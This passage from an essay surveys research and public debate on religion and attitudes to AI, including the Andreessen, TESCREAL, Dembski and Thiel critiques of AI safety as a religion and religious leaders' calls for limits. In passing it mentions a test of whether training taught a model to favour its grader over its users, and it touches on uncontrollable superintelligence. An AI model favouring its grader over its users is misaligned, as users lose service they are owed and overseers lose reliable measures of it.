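| Job | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 73 | 46 |
| Act as a fair judge | 65 | 35 |
| Write a complex book | 62 | 37 |
| Compose evocative music | 49 | 28 |
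| Develop a scientific theory | 33 | 26 |
| Hold a convincing online chat | 33 | 21 |
| Compose a top 40 song | 25 | 13 |

Anyone who says that a task requires experience, and also believes that machines feel nothing, is committed to the claim that machines can't do that task. Robert Marks made the same argument about lawyers and doctors. A third of the public thought that convincing chat requires experience, but judges have picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Those respondents can now conclude either that chatbots have experiences or that conversation doesn't require them. The analysis of religiosity did not cover these answers, so it does not show whether religious people were more likely to say yes.

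### Experiments on God and on human uniqueness

The study that seemed to connect religion most directly with AI has not held up. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) ran eight experiments with 2,462 people. They prompted some participants to think about God, then compared how willing the two groups were to take AI recommendations about films, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. Those prompted to think about God relied less on human advisers and were more willing to consider AI. Their explanation was that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes. Cutright suggested that businesses might benefit from introducing AI recommendations in more religious areas.

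Because participants were randomly assigned to think about God or not, a real difference between the groups would show that thinking about God caused it. But atheists can also think briefly about God, so the difference would not show the effect of being religious. A lifetime of belief could have a different effect.

Other researchers could not reproduce the result. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely repeated the five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as a failure and gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 between thinking about God and relying on AI for four of the five experiments. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a thousandth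 of the variation in people's choices, so even if the effect were real, it would be useless to a business.

Moore and colleagues did not repeat the three other experiments and could not say why their results differed. Karataş and Cutright (2024) give two possible reasons in the title of their reply, *Reply to Moore et al*: how well participants followed the instructions, and what they already thought of AI. The second is plausible, because many people had used ChatGPT by the time of the replication, but a condition proposed after a failed replication needs to be tested in a new experiment. For now there is no good evidence that thinking about God changes whether people accept advice from AI. Palm and colleagues still cited the original finding in 2025 without mentioning the replication.

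In a 2019 article, Adam Waytz and Liane Young found that people who are more averse to humans "playing God" condemn new scientific procedures more strongly than established ones. This held after the researchers adjusted for religious belief, political conservatism and worries about harm, so people who object in these terms are not necessarily religious. An atheist who says that AI companies are playing God may mean that the companies are claiming a power nobody should have. The evidence is mostly correlational and concerns science and technology in general, so it may not carry over to AI.

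The experiments on AI-labelled art by Millet, Buehler and colleagues, with about 1,700 people, are better evidence about human-centred beliefs. The researchers randomly assigned the labels, so the results show that the label itself lowered people's opinion of a work. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans are creative, but the researchers didn't randomly assign that belief. People who hold it may know more about art or dislike technology companies, and either could make them harsher judges of AI. To show that the belief itself matters, researchers would have to change it in some participants and see whether the effect of the label changed too. The belief may also be partly a reaction to AI, as Santoro and Monin's experiments suggest, as well as a reason for disliking what AI makes.

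### Whether AI weakens religion

AI may also affect religious belief. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that robots and AI make people less religious. People often turn to God for help with problems beyond human power, such as illness or a failed harvest. If machines seem able to solve these problems, people have less reason to pray. The researchers think automation differs in this respect from earlier technology because people credit it with almost supernatural abilities. After a day-long seminar on AI, 76 business executives were more inclined to say that automation lets humans "break" the laws of nature.

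A set of five studies tested whether religiosity declines as the use of robots grows. The first combined surveys of about two million people in 68 countries between 2006 and 2019 with each country's number of industrial robots. It measured religiosity by whether people said religion was an important part of their daily life. In countries with many robots, religiosity fell by about 3 per cent per decade, while in countries with few it hardly changed. The second compared 110 American metropolitan areas, using surveys of over a million people, and found a decline of about the same size where the number of robots had grown fastest.

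Neither study shows that robots caused the decline, despite the word "explains" in the title. The researchers adjusted the comparison between countries for wealth, population, mobile phones, electricity and attitudes to choice about having children, but not for education, which may both encourage automation and weaken religion. The measure also covers industrial robots, which are very different from chatbots. They mostly weld, lift and assemble, and few people in a country with many of them ever see one at work.

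The other three studies address the question more directly. One followed 69,021 New Zealanders over eleven years to see whether people whose jobs exposed them to AI were more likely to stop believing in God. Another followed the employees of an Indonesian organisation as it introduced AI. In both, more exposure to AI went with a decline in religiosity. Following the same people is better than comparing countries because it can show whether the exposure came before the loss of faith. But people choose their jobs, and those who go into work that uses AI may already have been becoming less religious. In the last study, the only experiment, people who learned about automation became less sure of their religious beliefs than people who learned about equally impressive scientific advances. This shows that learning about automation caused the difference, but Jackson and colleagues describe the effect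 as temporary, so the experiment doesn't show that it leads people to leave their religion.

If they are right, surveys that question people only once are harder to interpret. If some people who work with AI lose their faith, fewer of those who remain religious will know AI well. Palm and colleagues found that people who had used AI tools worried less about it, so religious people would look more worried on average even if their beliefs had never made anyone worry. Barna's finding that practising Christians use AI more than most suggests that this cannot fully explain the difference, at least in the United States. But Barna asked about tools that people mostly choose to use, while the New Zealand and Indonesian studies were about AI that people meet at work, which may affect faith differently.

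## How religious language affects the reception of AI safety arguments

Surveys and experiments have mostly measured how people's own religion affects their opinion of AI, but religion can also affect whose warnings they take seriously. Critics often dismiss the AI safety argument by calling it a religion. Meanwhile, a pope and several evangelical leaders have called for limits on AI, and they may reach people who would never read a computer scientist.

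### Apocalypse as a story pattern

The comparison with religion began in scholarship on optimism about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) argued that early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found the same three traits in popular science books about robots. Geraci (2010) expanded the article into a book, which discussed Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. They argued that people would one day copy their conscious selves into machines, which would take over the cosmos and live forever as pure mind.

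People who worry about AI safety fit this pattern badly. Moravec and Kurzweil welcomed a takeover by machines, while people concerned with safety are trying to prevent one, and they may be content with the world and their own bodies.

For a 2019 article in the journal *Zygon*, the anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists and people preoccupied with superintelligence, and described how expecting the same event made some of them hopeful and others despairing. In another article she compared Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, with Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong in which a future AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* ranks the Basilisk's following above that of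 Way of the Future, a church for worshipping AI. That seems to overstate the Basilisk's following, since most people who discuss it do so to explain why the reasoning fails.

Singler also collected tweets in which people said that "the algorithm" had blessed them, usually because a website had promoted their work. Her research suggests that people use religious words when a powerful system affects them and they can't see how it works. Neither she nor Geraci offers this pattern as evidence about what machines will do.

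### Andreessen's "cult"

Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay the firm published in June 2023, he wrote that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult". He supported this by copying out Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserting AI in brackets. By that definition, millenarians expect a total transformation of society that a devout group will bring about or survive, followed by a purified world.

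Andreessen inserted "AI bans" where the definition mentions the purified world. But a ban on AI would leave the world roughly as it was before, which is what most people who want one hope for. The definition is a better fit for Kurzweil, who is an optimist like Andreessen.

Andreessen also called the fear of extinction unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, and how anyone would know when the danger was getting close. These are good questions, and they don't depend on the word "cult". Researchers have since answered part of the first, for example by testing whether training taught OpenAI's o3 to prefer its grader to its users. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that ties stronger safeguards to particular dangerous abilities, one way to answer the second. Nobody can test the final claim, that a superintelligence would kill everyone, without risking that outcome.

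In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives, but he made an exception for the doomers because he thought they were so extreme. Babbage had made a similar exception for himself in 1837. Readers could dismiss Andreessen in the same way, since he wrote that AI might save the world and called developing it a moral obligation. Four months later he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which reads like a creed because many of its sentences begin with "We believe". This resemblance doesn't show that its economics are wrong.

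The charge became more serious in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the man police arrested had described himself as an "AI safetyist", and his parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. Andreessen wrote the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. Safety advocates overwhelmingly denounced the attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, insisted that "only law can prevent extinction".

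People who issue frightening warnings should consider who is listening, but whether a warning could lead an unstable person to violence has no bearing on whether it is true. Animal-rights activists have firebombed laboratories, for example, and that is not evidence about whether animals feel pain.

### A secular religion?

Andreessen wanted to separate the doomers from the builders, but the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group them together. In 2023 they coined TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them look forward to a future in which technology lets people, or their successors, overcome human limits and spread through space. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists treat the far future as a moral priority.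 Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents it as an explanation of why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

The paper's main charge is that these movements inherited the attitudes of eugenics. The religious comparison is more prominent in Torres's interviews. Torres grew up evangelical, lost that faith, and took up transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole". They later turned against transhumanism. They told Religion News Service that the movements promise immortality, an end to suffering and a heaven in outer space, and that people who have their bodies frozen are hoping for a resurrection. On this view, the doomers and the people who want to build AI as fast as possible belong to the same family of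 movements, though they quarrel with each other.

The historical part of Gebru and Torres's thesis has good support. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, and backers with ties to effective altruism provided early funding for Anthropic. The claim that this bundle of beliefs drives the whole industry is harder to support. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objects that Gebru and Torres ignore many strands in the history of AI. Ilya Sutskever says he expects AI to do everything people can because the brain is a biological computer. That reason doesn't depend on any of the seven movements, and Turing had a similar one before most of them existed.

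Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, thinks it is misleading to group Andreessen with people like Yudkowsky. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Brennan does admit that the two groups resemble each other, comparing them to Lutherans who hate other kinds of Lutherans more than anyone else.

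*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the complaint about millenarianism to theological and ideological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century. If this is right, both the prophecy and the suspicion of prophecy have religious roots, and a critic who thinks those roots discredit one has to explain why they don't discredit the other.

Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on the ancestry of these ideas. According to Jaiswal's summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they hold that nobody can make a system safe when its applications are undefined. Engineers test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but nobody can list every use of a machine that is supposed to do everything. An atheist, an evangelical or Yudkowsky could accept this argument.

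### AGI as an idol

William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, uses openly biblical language in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*. He argues that an idol puts something lesser in place of something greater and demands reverence for it. He relies on a passage in Isaiah about a man who fells a tree, burns part of it to keep warm and cook his food, and carves the rest into a god, forgetting that he made it. Dembski thinks people who worship AGI make the same mistake and degrade themselves by coming to see human beings as machines. His evidence that some people do worship it includes a report that Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI.

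Dembski says his essay is mainly a philosophical and scientific critique, not a religious one, but its religious and scientific arguments don't support each other as much as he suggests. The charge of idolatry is a moral claim, and it could be true of something that works well. The Bible also treats greed as idolatry, for example, even though the money people are greedy for is real. His claim that AGI will always remain science fiction is about performance, and nothing in Isaiah is evidence for or against it. He based this claim partly on the view that advances in AI had been confined to single domains, such as generating text or playing games. That was already a doubtful description of chatbots, and it is hard to maintain after 2026, when one general-purpose model proved theorems in dozens of fields.

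Dembski asks what would follow if a machine exceeded people in every ability, but sets the question aside because he sees no evidence that it should be taken seriously. He could have answered, as the Vatican did in *Antiqua et Nova*, that being made in the image of God does not depend on ability. The same document warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which "have mouths but do not speak". Unlike Dembski's warning, which depends partly on AI failing, this one becomes more persuasive if AI improves.

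The idolatry argument also affects how people hear warnings about AI. Someone persuaded by Dembski's performance claim will conclude that fear of superintelligence is as deluded as hope for it. Dembski says Elon Musk's worry is somewhat less urgent because AGI isn't imminent. Someone persuaded only by the moral claim may conclude that people who bow to their own creations are likely to lose control of them, which is a reason to support safety measures that the first person doesn't have.

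### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, gives religious believers a reason to oppose safety measures. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian teaching, appears before the end of the world and takes Christ's place. Journalists obtained recordings. According to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), he said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist, but that today he is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

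*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the argument that effective altruists are the Antichrist. According to this argument, the Antichrist will promise peace and safety while creating a global state in which nothing new happens. AI is the only technology that still offers a prospect of growth, so the Antichrist will try to slow it in the name of safety, as effective altruists want to do.

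The last step doesn't follow, because two people can want the same policy for opposite reasons. But Thiel's word "legionnaires" suggests a more modest and better argument. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that Thiel's legionnaires don't know whom they are serving. They campaign for worldwide treaties and regulators because they fear a catastrophe, and a tyrant later takes over these institutions. Someone who doesn't know the Bible can share this worry. Leo XIV also fears that a few people will use AI to rule everyone else, though he worries more about companies than about their regulators.

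Thiel grants that fears of an AI apocalypse should be taken seriously. He disagrees with safety advocates mainly about how powerful AI will be. He has guessed that it is "roughly on the scale of the internet in the late '90s", in which case a worldwide regulator would be a large sacrifice to avoid a modest danger. Yudkowsky expects AI to be far more powerful, and on that assumption the sacrifice looks small. Theology can't settle which guess is right, but mathematical results from 2026 count against Thiel's.

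Thiel's use of the Bible is also open to question. The phrase "peace and safety" comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where people say it just before destruction surprises them. *EA as Antichrist* points out that most interpreters take the verse to describe general complacency, not a slogan of the Antichrist, and that many safety advocates would say they are giving the warning while Thiel offers the false assurance. Yudkowsky replied that authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional Christian belief. This wouldn't settle anything for Yudkowsky, but it was a sensible reply to a Christian audience.

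Lichtenberg complains that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. That is a fair reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg adds that the theory closes the debate, since nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with the Antichrist's soldiers. Someone could still try to persuade soldiers who don't know whose side they are on, but listeners may miss this distinction when they hear the word "Antichrist."

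In 2026 Thiel called Pope Leo XIV an unwitting "Chinese communist agent" because the pope had asked governments to regulate AI, according to Walters (2026) in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports that at lectures in Nashville that autumn Thiel said the pope had taken up AI to distract people from the Church's sexual abuse scandals, and that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called on the industry in September to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Altman and Musk had backed him. Anyone who still attributes the warnings to a cult would have to include executives whose companies are building the technology.

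### How far the resemblance goes

Some of the parallels with religion are real. Many safety advocates expect a turning point after which human history as we know it will end. Some hope that a superintelligence with the right values would abolish disease and poverty, which would make it a saviour rather than a destroyer. The small group who saw the danger early, and who often know one another, are something like a chosen few. Brennan describes parties in the San Francisco area where half the guests think that the other half are driving humanity extinct. Some advocates have also made prophecies that failed. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

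Some people in the AI safety movement compare it to religion. While working on safety at OpenAI in 2022, Scott Aaronson jokingly divided the field into Orthodox and Reform branches and placed himself in the Reform one. In a reply to *The AI Messiah*, a forum post that likens warnings about AI to prophecy, someone who works in AI safety agreed that effective altruists, like religious fundamentalists, are ready to take strange ideas seriously. This person still thought the career was justified because the community has better ways of forming beliefs than most groups. Most groups think this about themselves, so a sceptic will want to see the community's track record.

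AI safety also differs greatly from religion. Its advocates don't worship AI, whereas members of Way of the Future set out to do so. Moynihan (2024), in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, considers the comparison to old apocalyptic beliefs trite by now, and emphasises that safety advocates want to avert the end they predict. In most religious accounts, God has fixed the end and believers prepare for it. Safety advocates would consider it their greatest success if people acted in time and the prediction never came true.

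Joseph Carlsmith published a probability for each claim in his argument and later revised the total, so critics can say exactly which number they dispute. Scripture doesn't usually present or revise its claims this way. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no single text for them to answer, whereas a religion based on scripture would normally have one.

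The critics' more serious complaint, which has some force, is that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on parables and analogies in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) where they should give evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the good behaviour of today's models tells us little about a superintelligence, because a system that could overpower us would face a situation no test had reproduced. They may be right, but people who hold this view can't learn much from reassuring results, and they should say in advance what would reassure them. The Thomist argument about thinking has the same difficulty, because nothing a machine does can count against it. The difficulty isn't peculiar to religion, and it doesn't affect the whole safety argument. Researchers can use current models to check predictions from Carlsmith's third claim, that safe systems are much harder to build than ones that merely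 look safe. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an argument with open questions, which is more useful than deciding what genre it belongs to.

A student essay, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, argues that resemblance to a religious narrative should count at least slightly against a prediction. Everyone who predicted that the world would end by a date now past was wrong, but nobody could have survived to record a success, so the record would contain only failures whether the forecasters' methods were good or bad. It is still reasonable to be suspicious of people who named a date and missed it, as Yudkowsky did, because the miss is evidence about their judgment.

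An AI warning's resemblance to a religious story is weak evidence about whether the warning is true, because the shared features appear in true and false warnings alike. Any warning about extinction describes an end, and any unfamiliar danger is first noticed by a small group. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* traces both the hopeful and the fearful versions of the AI story to science fiction, which would explain why they sound like older tales but not whether they are accurate. It is more useful to ask whether the person giving the warning has changed an estimate after learning something, and whether people without the same hopes and fears reach similar conclusions.

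### Religious leaders who asked for limits

Some religious leaders have taken public positions on AI. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders with ties to President Trump, wrote him an open letter about it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Moore also signed, as did Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI followed in May 2026.

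| Document | What its signatories or author endorsed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to President Trump | Fast development of useful AI tools, but no autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody can control; advice for the president on what AI should do as well as what it can do | A general slowdown |
| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Limits on other kinds of AI |
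| *Magnifica Humanitas* | Human responsibility for decisions, public oversight, an end to the race for ever more powerful systems | An argument that machines may escape control |

Moore and Rodriguez identified themselves to the president as people of faith, but their warning about uncontrollable machines doesn't depend on it, since people of other beliefs don't want such machines either. The warning was also consistent with the 2019 evangelical statement, because leaders who deny that a machine can have moral agency can still fear what it will do. The Statement on Superintelligence has no religious language, which made it easy for Hinton, who thinks machines are already conscious, to sign alongside a friar.

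Signatures of this kind show less institutional support than they seem to. Benanti signed as an individual, so his signature did not commit the Vatican, and Kim's did not commit the churches in his association. The encyclical does carry a pope's authority. RealClearReligion's *Pope Leo and the 'Babel Syndrome'* (2026) reports that Leo XIV set up a commission on AI the day after signing it, and that the commission brings together seven Vatican institutions.

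Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside AI models, attended the launch of Leo XIV's encyclical. The pope writes that developers cultivate these systems more than they build them, and Amodei had reported a year earlier that Olah often said they are "grown more than they are built". Olah and the pope agree that people don't understand the systems well enough. They are more likely to disagree about Anthropic's attempts to give its models good values, because the pope objects to a few companies deciding what is moral for everyone. Olah's attendance shows that at least one developer wanted to take part in the discussion, but it is not evidence that Anthropic accepts the encyclical or that the pope accepts the company's view of the risks.

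Other readers focused more on whom the encyclical opposed. Colsy (2026), in *Is Magnifica Humanitas aimed at Peter Thiel’s techno-political empire?*, describes the encyclical's choice between a new Tower of Babel and the patient rebuilding of a city, as Nehemiah rebuilt Jerusalem. Dembski had also compared AGI to Babel, so a pope who wants oversight of AI and an evangelical who thinks AGI impossible can use the same story. Conservative Christians have not uniformly sided with either the pope or Thiel. A commentator at The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, found hazards in Thiel's theology but thought he was right to warn about a comforting administrator who gathers power by promising safety from catastrophe.

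### What experiments have measured

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, among others, say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they showed news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society (such as bias), or its benefits, then asked how worried participants were about various dangers.

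Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned every group much more. Worrying about one danger therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about another. But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and they don't show what happens over years. Nor do they show whether legislators and editors, who have limited time, neglect one subject for the other, so Bender and Hanna could still be right about them.

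On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether to mention extinction at all, under the heading *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* The site also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who doubts that AI will cause human extinction but still thinks this is the time for prudent steps. The word did not put him off, but he is only one reader, and publishers choose quotes from readers who were impressed.

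There seems to be no published experiment that compares how people respond to the same AI safety argument with and without religious language, or with and without an endorsement from a pope or pastor. Claims about how religious language affects audiences are therefore largely untested. Andreessen evidently expected the word "cult" to discredit the argument, and others may expect a pope's support to win over believers, but neither effect seems to have been tested in this way.

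Research on Pope Francis's 2015 environmental encyclical, *Laudato Si'*, suggests caution about expecting religious language to win broad support for AI safety arguments. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues found in a 2017 experiment that Americans who briefly saw a picture of Francis were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue. But in *Cross-Pressuring Conservative Catholics?* (2016), Nan Li and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the encyclical and found that people who had heard of it were not more concerned about climate change overall. Awareness of the encyclical was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics, whose church and political allies disagreed, tended to rate the pope as less credible on climate change.

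American opinion on climate change had divided along party lines long before Francis wrote about it. Opinion on AI has not divided as sharply, so Leo XIV may be better received than Francis was. But Thiel, whom many conservatives admire, now says the pope is using AI to make himself popular. To learn whether the speaker or the wording changes minds, researchers will have to vary them separately, because a listener may reject an argument about idols from a pope and accept it from an engineer.
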